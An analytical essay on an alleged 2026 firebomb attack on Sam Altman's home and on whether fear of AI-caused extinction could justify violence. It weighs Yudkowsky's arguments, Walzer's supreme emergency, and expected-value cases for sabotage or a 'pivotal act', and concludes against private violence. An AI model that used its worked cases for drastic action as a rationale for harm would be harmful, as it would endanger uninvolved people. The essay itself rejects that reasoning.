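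### The attack of April 10, 2026

Federal prosecutors allege that the accused, a 20-year-old from Texas, traveled to San Francisco to kill Sam Altman and threw a Molotov cocktail at his home (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The fire burned part of a gate. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there, and nobody was hurt.

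He was carrying a document in three parts, according to *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026). The first part stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and it listed other AI executives and investors. The second was about "our impending extinction" and the danger of AI. The third was a letter telling Altman that, if he lived, he should take it as a sign to redeem himself. By Villalobos's account, the accused wrote that since he was going to advocate killing, he had to "lead by example" and show that he was sincere. He apparently did not argue that Altman's death would stop AI.

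The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. The state charges include attempted murder and attempted arson, with penalties from 19 years to life. El Nuevo Día's *Hombre acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI se declara* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5.

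His lawyers deny that he meant to hurt anyone. They called the case "a property crime at best" and said he was in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). His parents said that he had never harmed anybody and had recently developed mental health problems. The Associated Press (2026) reported that, according to his public defender, he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI.

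The journalist Mills interviewed the suspect in January. *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman* (Mills, 2026) describes his posts on the chat server of a group called Stop AI, where he asked whether the group would ban him for talking about violence. When one of Mills's colleagues asked what he meant, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to the man arrested for the 2024 killing of a health insurance executive. The FBI says the Altman suspect planned his attack. In June, police were also trying to identify a woman who they thought might have helped him, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026). A person can plan an attack over months and still be seriously ill, so the prosecution and the defense may both be partly right.

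At a hearing on July 8, his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. His diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which is treatment instead of prosecution, but the defense was not requesting it at that stage. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026) reports that the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. The case had not yet gone to trial, and he is presumed innocent.

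PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, told the authorities that the suspect was not a member but had posted several times on its online forum two years earlier. SFist's *Young Man Who Allegedly Came From Texas to Kill Sam Altman Makes* (2026) reports that statement and quotes Altman's response. Altman wrote that much of the criticism of his industry "comes from sincere concern about the incredibly high stakes" and that fear of AI is justified. He asked everyone to tone down their rhetoric and tactics, and said he had underestimated the power of words and narratives.

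### What the accusation leaves out

Some critics go further and suggest that if expecting extinction would justify murder, the expectation must be wrong. Yudkowsky calls this argument deranged in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, which he wrote in response to the attack, and it is certainly a bad one. Whether a superhuman system would kill people depends on how the system works, not on what a violent person might do with the answer.

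The charge of inconsistency is more serious, because what people are willing to do often does reveal what they believe. But the charge assumes that violence would help, a premise the critics seldom state. Yudkowsky says he gets blank stares when he asks them to imagine a headline reporting his arrest for attacking an AI company, and whether they would then conclude that superintelligence was never going to happen.

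He offers two comparisons. A parent whose child has cancer gains nothing by killing puppies, whether the parent is 10 percent or 99.9 percent sure of the diagnosis. In 1945, many people thought that if every country got nuclear weapons, somebody would eventually use them. They worked on international controls. They didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove they meant it, because that would not have stopped the bomb from spreading.

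One reader objected that the puppies make the comparison too easy. Nobody thinks puppies cause cancer, but Altman does have some influence on AI, and a would-be attacker probably thinks that removing him would at least buy time. The reader is right that an answer has to deal with that thought, because it is the one a potential attacker is likely to have. The rest of Yudkowsky's essay does deal with it, in an argument that comes down to three premises:

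1. Stopping one person, company or country does not change where AI is heading.
2. Only an international ban, enforced everywhere, could change it.
3. Private violence makes such a ban harder to get.

If all three premises are true, no degree of pessimism makes private violence reasonable. Under the first premise, the chance of rescue in the earlier threshold formula is zero.

### Would removing one person buy time?

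Yudkowsky argues for the first premise on the grounds that everyone in AI development is replaceable. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to shut it down, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed all its AI research, the researchers would go elsewhere. If a government ruined one company, the others would buy the chips it would have used. Many researchers are working on the same problem, so if one of them didn't make the next discovery, someone else would make another a few months later.

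OpenAI's history supports this. When its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it named an interim chief executive the same day, and Microsoft soon offered jobs to the whole staff. Altman was back within a week, and AI development did not pause in the meantime.

The premise also explains why AI differs from many other causes. Preventing the construction of one coal-fired power plant keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air, which helps even if every other plant is built. Blocking one AI project has no such proportional benefit. Yudkowsky made the same point to people proposing a national halt to new data centers, telling them that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data center abroad. They later added a restriction on chip exports to their proposal.

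But "does not change where AI is heading" is too strong if Yudkowsky means that a short delay is worthless. His own plan needs time for governments to agree, so an extra month in which they might do so has some value. That value then has to be weighed against the damage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments have a 20 percent chance of agreeing on an effective ban in time, and that each extra month would add half a percentage point. Suppose also that an attack on an executive would reduce that chance by a tenth, or two points. The attack would have to delay the entire industry by more than four months to make up for that loss. Removing one executive would cause far less delay, because every laboratory would keep its staff and computers. The value of extra time therefore weakens the first premise slightly, but it does not justify violence. It also makes the third premise more important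 than Yudkowsky's comparison with cancer suggests.

The premise is also about removing people, so it doesn't imply that individuals never matter. Jacob Coxon's resignation presumably did little to slow Anthropic's research, but it had a large effect because of what he said in public and because lawmakers believed him, and an attacker gives up that kind of influence.

AI researchers often excuse their work by saying that if they quit, someone else would do it. Yudkowsky admits that this is true, "whether or not you consider it an excuse." This is awkward for his side, because people who use the same premise to argue against violence can't also tell each researcher that quietly resigning would save the world. They can still blame researchers for taking part in something dangerous.

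### Would only a treaty do?

Yudkowsky's second premise follows from the first if the danger is as he describes it. A ban in one country would leave other countries free to build the system that kills everyone, so the ban has to be worldwide. He would move the specialized chips that train and run large AI systems into a limited number of data centers allowed to operate only under international supervision.

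His precedent is nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building them. Since then, governments have greatly slowed their spread without putting everybody under the daily control of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on much of this despite hating each other, because neither expected to fare well in a nuclear war.

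Readers raised two doubts about the nuclear precedent. First, governments built the nuclear regime after Hiroshima and strengthened it after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them, but a catastrophe with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it. Second, AI makes money, whereas no company was selling nuclear weapons to a mass market when governments decided to restrict them. Both are reasons to think a treaty less likely, and a pessimist may well find them convincing.

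But neither gives the pessimist a reason to turn to violence. If the treaty is impossible and nothing else would work, an attack wouldn't work either. If national laws, better security or ordinary technical research would be enough, peaceful work has more routes to success than Yudkowsky thinks, and an attack could damage all of them.

### Does violence hurt the cause?

Yudkowsky's evidence for the third premise is that nonviolent civil movements reach their goals more often than violent ones, especially in countries with functioning police, and that movements that abandon their morals lose the sympathy of the public and politicians. Some enthusiasts for faster AI development had also been taunting the pessimists online for not being violent, and he told young readers that people who taunt you into a fight expect to gain from it. That is sensible advice, but an opponent's guess that violence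 would hurt the movement isn't strong evidence that it would.

Critics in the discussion pointed to the American Revolution, whose leaders took up arms and won. One also mentioned the Weathermen, an American group that bombed buildings in the 1970s and some of whose members later held good university posts. The Weathermen are a weak example, because their members' later careers don't show that the bombings achieved the group's aims. The Revolution is a better example, but it was a war fought by an organized rival government with an army, so we can learn little from it about one person with a firebomb in a country with elections and police.

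The same critic also gave two reasons why violence might look less effective than it is. Violent movements that win write the histories and play down their violence, and researchers may find it hard to publish a paper concluding that violence works. Another participant, who had reviewed the research on protest, was 80 percent confident that violent protest doesn't work but only 40 percent confident that it backfires. That review included a meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues (2021) of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Reading about nonviolent protest made people more favorable to the cause by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Reading about violent protest made them very slightly less favorable, but this effect could easily have been chance.

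So the evidence that violence wins no sympathy is stronger than the evidence that it destroys sympathy. Most of this research is about crowds, and a single attempted killing may have different effects.

The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. Dozens of lawmakers took up the danger of AI five months after the attack on Altman's home, so a single attack did not close the political route. But this one injured nobody, and the leaders of the movement condemned it at once. A death, or a series of attacks, would have tested the lawmakers' patience much more. Listeners might then have heard a threat in Coxon's warning that companies were gambling with people's lives.

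### State force and private violence

Yudkowsky does not claim to be against force, and he says a ban on superintelligence would depend on it, as every law does, because a person who refuses to pay taxes, then refuses to pay the fine, and then tries to escape from jail may eventually be shot. He distinguishes between two forms of force.

In a well-run state, force is predictable and avoidable because it comes from a few known sources, such as the city and the national government, whose rules an ordinary person can learn and obey. Private violence can come from anyone, for reasons the victim may never have heard of, and obeying a rule doesn't guarantee safety from it. People are right to feel less threatened by someone who calls for a law than by someone who calls for attacks in the street. Yudkowsky writes that Altman should have to fear only the same law as everyone else, and should be able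 to avoid that too by not building a superintelligence.

He accepts that predictable force can still be unjust, since a peasant who knows how much of the harvest the landlord will take is still being robbed.

One reader agreed that predictable force is valuable but denied that states always use force predictably or that only states can. In the English Civil War, Parliament fought Charles I because he was breaking rules that both sides had recognized, and its claim to be in the right rested more on those rules than on its being part of the state. Governments also often exempt themselves from the rules. This is a good correction, and it means that a government's approval doesn't by itself make force lawful in Yudkowsky's sense. But it doesn't justify a lone attacker, who follows no shared rules and whose targets can't appeal to anyone.

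### The data center strike

Yudkowsky's own 2023 proposal in *TIME* is the hard case for the distinction. He called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Opponents have since quoted him as wanting to bomb data centers, a phrase he didn't use, and treated the article as a disguised call for violence. He replies that he was plainly describing states defending a ban that already worked, and that someone with a truck bomb would attack one data center while all the others kept running.

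He is right about the article but less justified in dismissing all talk of nuclear strikes as invention. In an earlier interview, he had imagined a future treaty that the United States and China would both use nuclear weapons to enforce. He has since withdrawn the example and apologized for it. He now says that a conventional missile would be enough and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first is one of the great achievements of the last century.

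The proposal meets Yudkowsky's own standard fairly well for governments. The signatories would state the penalty as clearly as possible, and any government could avoid the strike by shutting down the data center. Yudkowsky thinks plain language matters because vague threats have led to wars. He cites an account in which Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook the polite phrasing of British warnings for weakness.

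The justification is weaker for everyone else. The rule would bind countries that never signed the treaty, which makes it closer to an order from the strong to the weak than to an agreed law. A technician at the data center or someone living nearby may have no say in what the government does and no warning of the strike. If the country retaliated with nuclear weapons, it could kill people on the other side of the world. Yudkowsky considers this possibility for North Korea, which he says has about fifty bombs, and thinks it would not retaliate because it would fare so badly. He may be right, but the rest of the world would share the risk that he is wrong.

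Because of that risk, the proposal also depends heavily on the danger being real. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance that a country ignores the threat, and a one in fifty chance that the resulting strike leads to nuclear war. The policy then carries a one in a thousand chance of nuclear war for each country that might be tempted. Someone who thinks an unsupervised data center has a one in ten chance of ending humanity should accept that risk, but someone who thinks the chance is one in a million should not. The justification therefore requires governments to be convinced that the danger is serious, and most are not yet.

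Yudkowsky's first premise applies to states as well. If one government destroyed a foreign data center before any ban existed, the remaining data centers would keep running and the attacked country would have a new reason to hurry. Such a strike might be legal under the attacker's own law, but it would be useless for the same reason as the truck bomb. The *TIME* proposal differs from private violence mainly because it includes a general ban, and much less because a government would give the order.

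### If the law refuses to act

A reader of the essay asked what people should do when lawmakers refuse to act. AI companies have more money for lobbying than almost anyone, and they may be able to block every measure that would work.

The reply in the discussion was that if governments have decided to protect AI development as a military priority, private violence would have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces, among others. Winning a vote is hard, but much easier than that. The reply is correct, and it shows that the question confuses how likely the world is to be lost with how well an attack would work. A government's refusal makes the loss more likely, but it probably also makes an attack less effective, because a government that favors the companies would respond by protecting them.

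A defender of violence can answer that it is meant to send a signal, not to defeat an army. People go on hunger strike to show they are serious, and news of someone willing to break the law might convince the public that the situation is extreme. The accused's note about showing sincerity seems to express the same idea.

An attack is a poor signal of deep conviction. Another reader observed that it can equally look like insanity, in the attacker and then in everyone who shares the attacker's fears. In this case the defense itself says that the accused was psychotic. After an attack, people first ask who might be next. With a hunger striker, they may ask what drove the person to it, because someone who risks only their own life gives the public little reason to fear their cause.

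A government's refusal is also rarely final, as Congress's change of attitude during 2026 showed. People can pressure a reluctant government by striking, suing, resigning, leaking evidence of wrongdoing, blocking an entrance and accepting arrest, or voting its members out. Some of these tactics break the law, but all of them leave the decision with other people. If they all fail, the pessimist may be in the terrible position of having no good option left, but violence would still be useless.

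### If violence could work

Yudkowsky's essay argues explicitly from consequences that violence "would not work." He prefers this answer because he thinks it should satisfy everybody, whereas many readers would be unconvinced by the reply that people who fear extinction are moral and don't commit murder.

The drawback of that choice is that if violence is wrong only because it wouldn't work, it might be right under different facts. Suppose AI development depended on one irreplaceable person. The first premise would then be false. The third would still count against an attack, but the possible gains and losses would have to be weighed as in any other case, and the essay's simple answer would no longer hold.

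Readers noticed this, and some asked whether Yudkowsky was saying that terrorism would be worth it if it were practical. He said he was not, and pointed them to an older essay in which he argues that the ends don't justify the means among humans, because human judgment is too easily corrupted. Others in AI safety said that trying to kill Altman was evil for the usual reasons. Moral rules against killing hold whatever the consequences, so they don't depend on how replaceable an executive is.

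The practical argument, that violence would not work, is also least reliable for the people who most need to hear it. It depends on a potential attacker judging correctly whether a plan would work, and someone in an acute crisis is badly placed to do so. Even among people who are well, the person who decides that violence would now work is likely to be the one who has overestimated the plan. Someone who has ruled out killing does not have to judge this correctly.

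But the moral and practical reasons against violence work well together. Someone who thinks the end of the world overrides a moral rule may still listen to an argument that the attack would be futile.

### Whether despair makes people extreme

The critics could be wrong that expecting extinction logically justifies violence, but still be right that people who hear extinction predicted often enough may be tempted to draw that conclusion.

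*Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (Tausch and colleagues, 2011) provides the best-known evidence, from three surveys. The researchers questioned 332 people about student protests against tuition fees in Germany, 156 Indian Muslims about their group's disadvantages, and 466 British Muslims about British foreign policy. In each survey, they compared people's emotions and their belief that collective action could succeed with their readiness for ordinary protest and for more extreme action. The more people believed collective action could succeed, the readier they were for ordinary protest and the less inclined they were to extreme action.

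Anger was associated mainly with ordinary protest, and contempt with extreme action. Tausch and colleagues suggest that contemptuous people have given up on the other side, whereas angry people still want it to change.

The fourth premise of the argument from hopelessness, that ordinary restraint and cooperation have no real chance, is uncomfortably close to the attitude that accompanied support for extreme action in the surveys. Yudkowsky conveyed much the same attitude in his 2022 post when he predicted that nobody would listen, though he also told readers to avoid desperate schemes.

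Surveys of this kind can't show that despair causes extremism. They measured beliefs and attitudes at the same time, so people who already favored extreme action may have come to think less of peaceful protest. Illness, isolation or contempt for the authorities might also produce both attitudes. Expressing support on a questionnaire is very different from attacking someone. Respondents were also thinking about disputes between groups, in which they could hope to gain something for their side. Someone who expects AI to kill everybody is in a different situation and may withdraw, since resignation is also a natural response to hopelessness.

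Even if the link is causal, it would be little help in predicting what any particular person will do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one in 100,000 people who fear AI but believe in peaceful remedies would ever attack someone, and that losing this belief triples the risk. Three in 100,000 hopeless people would then attack someone, and it would be absurd to treat the other 99,997 as suspects. But three attacks instead of one would matter a great deal to the movement as a whole.

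The April case can't confirm the pattern. Mills read the accused's posts as saying that the time had come for violence, which sounds like a loss of faith in other methods. But the defense lawyer describes the accused as a supporter of peaceful measures who fell ill. If the illness explains the attack, his opinion of peaceful measures may have had little to do with it.

Some critics conclude that people should stop talking about extinction because a disturbed listener will eventually act on it. Yudkowsky accepts that leaders have a duty to tell their followers to stay peaceful, but not that they must keep silent about a danger to everyone because of what one disturbed person might do. It is hard to see how any society could discuss war or disease under that rule. The surveys suggest a more modest precaution, which is to accompany frightening warnings with an honest account of what ordinary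 people can still do. This makes the warnings safer if people become extreme because they lose faith in peaceful action. A speaker who thinks the chances are poor can say so and still explain why writing to a senator does more good than throwing a firebomb.

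## Whether moral rules lapse when all seems lost

Many people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even when the killing would do some good, but would allow it if enough were at stake, such as the survival of a whole city. Philosophers call this position threshold deontology. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, and the threshold is the point at which the stakes are so high that an act should be judged by its consequences instead.

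A pessimist can use this idea to defend the argument from hopelessness when it is unclear whether a drastic act's expected benefits outweigh its harms, as is the case for every real drastic act. No stake is higher than humanity's survival, so the pessimist can say that the usual rules against sabotage, breaking treaties and perhaps killing have already lapsed.

Even if the stakes are high enough for moral rules to lapse, that only removes an objection to a drastic act and doesn't supply a reason to perform it. Without a rule to follow, people have to judge the act by its consequences, and the pessimist has just admitted to not knowing what those would be.

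Many useful lines are blurry, so it isn't too worrying when critics of thresholds ask why a rule should give way for a million lives and not for 999,999. Small probabilities cause more trouble. Suppose the rule against killing gives way when each death saves at least 1,000 lives on average, and a plan would kill ten people for a one in 100,000 chance of saving all eight billion. The plan saves 80,000 lives on average, or 8,000 for each person killed, so it passes easily even though it will almost certainly save no one. When everyone's life is at stake, nearly any scheme passes this kind of test, so a usable theory of emergencies needs further conditions.

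### Walzer's supreme emergency

The political philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), took the phrase "supreme emergency" from Winston Churchill and limited it to dangers that are both imminent and of an "unusual and horrifying kind".

Walzer wants to exclude what he calls the back-to-the-wall argument, that any action is permitted once ordinary resistance is hopeless. The British politician Stanley Baldwin argued this way in 1932, when he doubted that any treaty against bombing would hold in wartime because a man about to be killed will use whatever weapon he has. Walzer replies that people don't always attack the innocent to save themselves, and that they often have a duty to accept the risk, even of death. Leaders must also consider what defeat would bring, because they are responsible for other people's lives. The massacre of a people might justify attacking the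 innocent, but the loss of some territory would not.

Walzer's example is Britain from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. In June 1940 British bomber crews still had orders to identify and aim at particular targets. After the German raid on Coventry that November, their commanders told them simply to aim at the center of a city, and by early 1942 crews had to aim at built-up areas instead of dockyards or factories. The bombing killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians. Walzer argues, with hesitation, that British leaders could override those civilians' rights while a Nazi victory was close and they had no other way to strike back. Most of the victims died in later raids, after the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war, and he doesn't excuse those raids.

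Churchill had declared a supreme emergency too early. In the first months of the war, he wanted to mine the waters of neutral Norway because ships carried Swedish iron ore through them to Germany. Britain laid the mines on April 8, 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day. Walzer thinks the invasion was a response to months of British planning, which Hitler's agents had followed. The Norwegians lost their freedom, and the Germans kept their ore for the rest of the war, as they would have if Britain had respected Norway's neutrality. British planners had overestimated what the mines could achieve, and they were hoping for a quick victory rather than trying to avert defeat. Churchill had argued that Britain's just cause entitled it to break the rules. Walzer answers that a just cause may give Britain more rights against Germany, but it takes none away from the Norwegians, who had attacked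 nobody.

Human extinction would certainly be horrifying enough for Walzer, but imminence is harder to judge. Christiano warns of a possible takeover within three years, which is soon, but legislators can do a good deal in that time. A defender of drastic action can fairly reply that imminence depends on when the last chance to act will pass, which may be long before the catastrophe. But this makes imminence even harder to judge. In the summer of 1940 British leaders could see the German army across the Channel, whereas a would-be saboteur has to guess when the last chance will come and could easily guess too early, as Churchill did. Walzer adds that even a real emergency doesn't permit attacks on the innocent while other means of winning remain, so his exception can apply only if premise 4 of the argument from hopelessness is true.

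Walzer also grants the exception only to political communities. An individual in mortal danger may attack only the attackers. He admits he isn't sure how to explain the difference. The number of lives at stake can't explain it, because large nations would then have more license than small ones. His best answer is that people can live in a world where murders sometimes happen, but a world where conquerors enslave or massacre entire peoples would be unbearable. A saboteur could argue that this reasoning covers anyone able to prevent extinction. But a democratic government has to answer to the people it claims to be saving, while a saboteur acts without having been chosen by anyone.

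### Objections to the exception

Some just war theorists hold that civilians' immunity from attack is absolute. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, contrasts this view with Walzer's, which allows an exception in a supreme emergency. Bellamy (2022), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, thinks leaders don't need an exception that lets them aim at civilians, because the ordinary rule of proportionality already lets them accept more unintended harm to civilians when more is at stake.

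The exception is also hard to limit. Benbaji, in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, points out that Walzer defends the bombing as the lesser evil, not as a response to earlier Nazi attacks on civilians. But if only the size of the evil matters, Britain would have been equally justified in bombing a neutral city, had that been a better way to stop Hitler. Jeremy Waldron's *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* raises the question of whether an enemy could claim the exception too. If two governments each expected the other's AI project to destroy them, both could declare a supreme emergency, and each would then feel entitled to sabotage the other.

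Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer against the charge that he allows states to do what he condemns terrorists for doing. Lund argues that the supreme emergency exception is very narrow and fits the value Walzer places on political communities. A private saboteur can't rely on this defense, because it reserves the exception for nations fighting a just war.

Walzer's theory also doesn't support premise 2, that harm in a lost world is morally irrelevant. He insists that the victims' rights remain fully in force when leaders override them, and he later wrote that these leaders are guilty even if they had to do it. According to Bellamy, the philosopher Brian Orend calls such a situation a moral tragedy because every option seriously wrongs somebody.

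### The more hopeless, the less likely to work

Just war theorists traditionally say that a government may go to war only with a reasonable hope of success, because otherwise people die for nothing. Orend applies the same condition to supreme emergencies. He adds that leaders should act only as a last resort, announce what they intend to do, and appeal to other countries for help. A secret plan to wreck a laboratory fails the requirement to announce it.

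Philosophers who study self-defense also consider the chance of success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a victim who has a 90 percent chance of surviving by killing an attacker and a 10 percent chance by breaking the attacker's arm. Killing seems necessary in this case, but it may be wrong if breaking the arm would work 70 percent of the time. *The Limits of Self-Defense* defines the necessary option as the one with the best trade-off between its chance of preventing harm and the harm it causes.

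Pessimism has opposite effects on these two conditions. Doubt about laws and treaties makes a drastic act look more like a last resort, but doubt about the control problem leaves fewer worlds for it to rescue. Suppose 97 percent of worlds are lost, and a plan would rescue a tenth of those lost by default. If half of the lost worlds are lost by default, the plan has about a 5 percent chance of saving humanity. If only one in twenty is, the situation is more desperate, but the plan's chance is ten times lower, at about half of one percent.

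A defender of drastic action can argue that a half-percent chance of success is reasonable when everyone will otherwise die, just as a dying patient can sensibly try an experimental operation. But the patient consents and risks only their own short remaining life. If the situation is not hopeless, drastic action risks the lives of people who would have survived, without their consent.

### The Warsaw Ghetto and the defense of honor

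A strict requirement of success permits people to kill in self-defense only when killing is likely to save them. In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw Ghetto took up arms against the Germans who had come to deport them to the Treblinka death camp. Yitzhak Zuckerman, one of their leaders, later described the uprising as "a war of less than a thousand people against a mighty army", in an interview reprinted in Echoes & Reflections' *Personal Testimonies* (2017). The strict requirement has the ugly consequence that the fighters should have surrendered.

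In a 2008 paper quoted at length in Hereth's *Honorable Survivors* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Statman keeps the success condition but argues that success depends on what the defenders are trying to protect. The Warsaw Ghetto fighters knew they were almost certainly doomed, and they fought for their honor. By resisting, they showed the Germans, themselves and anyone who might hear of it that they were not objects to be trodden on. Statman thinks determined resistance always achieves this goal, even if every fighter dies. Mordechai Anielewicz, who led the uprising, seems to have seen it similarly. He wrote during the fighting that his life's dream had come true, because Jewish self-defense in the ghetto had become a fact.

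A pessimist about AI might borrow this reasoning and say that if humanity is going to die, it should at least die fighting. The thought is attractive because it drops premise 3, so the act wouldn't need any chance of rescuing anyone.

But Statman's reasoning covers only harm to attackers. According to the *Self-Defense* entry, someone who wrongly threatens another person's life may lose the right not to be harmed in response, but an innocent bystander keeps that right. Harming the bystander therefore requires a lesser-evil justification, meaning that the good achieved must be much greater than the harm. In one of the entry's cases, a victim can stop an attacker only with a grenade that will also injure a bystander. Suppose instead that the grenade would kill the bystander and couldn't save the victim. The attacker might still have no right to complain, but defending the victim's honor would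 not justify killing the bystander.

If the world can still be saved, everyone who would have survived is a bystander to the drastic act. At a 97 percent chance of doom, the act described earlier that rescues nothing causes more than seventy million expected deaths, and a heroic last stand can't justify that. The Warsaw fighters also weren't relying on a forecast, because the Germans had already deported most of the ghetto's inhabitants to their deaths, and no peaceful solution was in progress that the shooting might have ruined.

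A pessimist might argue that AI developers are the attackers and have therefore lost their right not to be harmed. Philosophers disagree about when someone loses that right. Some require the person to be blameworthy. Others require only that the person be of sound mind, in control and aware of the danger, which might seem to describe a few AI executives who talk openly about extinction. But even on this broader view, defenders must not do needless harm while peaceful means remain, and attacking the developers would still endanger bystanders.

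It isn't clear that honor requires violence. Joseph Bowen's *Necessity and Liability* argues that Statman must show why harming the attacker affirms a victim's honor better than some harmless act would. Hereth argues that violence isn't necessary if victims can keep their honor without fighting, and that if they can't, the Jews who did not fight lost theirs, which Hereth finds morally atrocious. *Against Moral Taint* (2021) still considers honor the best candidate for what a doomed defender protects. Other philosophers justify hopeless resistance as protest, but someone who believes AI will kill everyone can protest without hurting anybody.

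### Yudkowsky on selling one's ethics

In his 2022 post on dying with dignity, Yudkowsky briefly argues for keeping moral rules when everything seems lost. "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure," he wrote. Someone who lies or kills to save the world, and doesn't save it, has given up their ethics for nothing. This reverses premise 2, because if the coming catastrophe makes an act's harm meaningless, it also makes most of the act's good meaningless.

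Yudkowsky wrote that no extreme and unethical act would really save the world. Like his case against private violence, this argument leaves open that a plan that worked might be right. His restraint therefore depends on rejecting premise 3, and the argument wouldn't deter a reader who was confident in a plan.

Yudkowsky thinks such readers usually count too few consequences. When asked whether to rob a bank and give the money to the poor, they count the poor people helped. They may also feel that robbery is wrong because nobody could store money safely if everyone did it, but they treat this as a matter of ethics and leave it out of the calculation. He advises people who reason this way to stop calculating and trust their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

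Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* deals with the confident planner more directly. Humans evolved in groups where it was an advantage to gain power and to believe sincerely that one would use it for everybody's good. People who believe this often go on to serve themselves. Someone who concludes "I should take power for the good of the tribe" would therefore probably feel just as sure whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky recommends a rule against seizing power even when that seems beneficial. He defends the rule by its consequences, since people whose judgment is unreliable in this way do better by following it.

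Suppose, with invented numbers, that seizing power would be right in one of every hundred cases in which people consider it. They recognize the good case nine times in ten, and they mistake one in ten of the bad cases for good ones. Only about one in twelve of the people who become convinced is right. Even if they misjudged just one bad case in a hundred, slightly more than half of the convinced people would be wrong. The unilateralist's curse requires several people who could act, but this problem can arise even when only one person can.

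Philosophers often test moral rules with cases in which killing one person will certainly save five. Yudkowsky replies that humans can't be in that position, because their certainty about such things isn't trustworthy. He accepts that an artificial mind without this fault might be right to kill the one.

The essay applies very well to a company that decides it must build superintelligence first and use it to stop everyone else. It applies less well to a saboteur who expects to spend decades in prison and gains no power. Self-interest usually discourages such sabotage, so the saboteur's conviction is harder to dismiss as disguised ambition, although people also want to be heroes. A rule that always forbids seizing power will also give the wrong answer in the rare case where seizing it would be right. It is still the better rule if wrongly seizing power does great damage, as a failed pivotal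 act would, but not if it does hardly any.

### When every option is bad

One writer on existential risk worries that there may be no option that is effective, safe and acceptable to everyone. People would then be tempted either to gamble on a step that might save humanity but could kill a great many people if it failed, or to block every such step because it endangers somebody. The writer doesn't claim to know which is worse. The example given of gambling is Yudkowsky's willingness to risk a billion deaths for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky published that standard only two months after his remark about the price of ethics. The two statements are consistent if he would break a rule only for something that worked.

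Refusing to gamble can lead to more deaths. Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of survival, and a plan that would kill 10,000 people raises it to 12 percent, even after accounting for the chance that the plan causes an extinction humanity would otherwise have avoided. With about 8 billion people alive, refusing the plan gives up 160 million expected lives to spare 10,000. People who think the rule against killing is absolute must accept that result. Most threshold deontologists, who think the rule gives way when enough lives are at stake, would reject it, and their position would be hard to argue against if the figures were reliable.

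However, this defense of gambling still depends on premises 3 and 4, that the two points are real and that no cleaner plan would gain as much. It doesn't depend on premise 2, since the 10,000 deaths count in full. And someone who has given up on laws and treaties may describe the choice as one between a terrible plan and doing nothing, when the real alternative is to keep working on them.

The same writer suggests that a gamble is easier to defend if critics have searched hard for a safer plan and found none, if the disaster is very close, and if the people at risk have agreed to the gamble or at least share the danger equally. It is much harder to defend if the people who decide are sheltered from the results. A treaty that many governments have debated could meet several of these conditions, even if it allowed military enforcement, but saboteurs acting in secret can't get the agreement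 of the people they endanger.

People who block a risky plan have obligations too. They should be able to say in advance how much risk they would accept and what evidence would persuade them, so that others can try to meet that standard. Their position is weakest when they have no alternative to offer and demand a proof of safety that no plan could provide.
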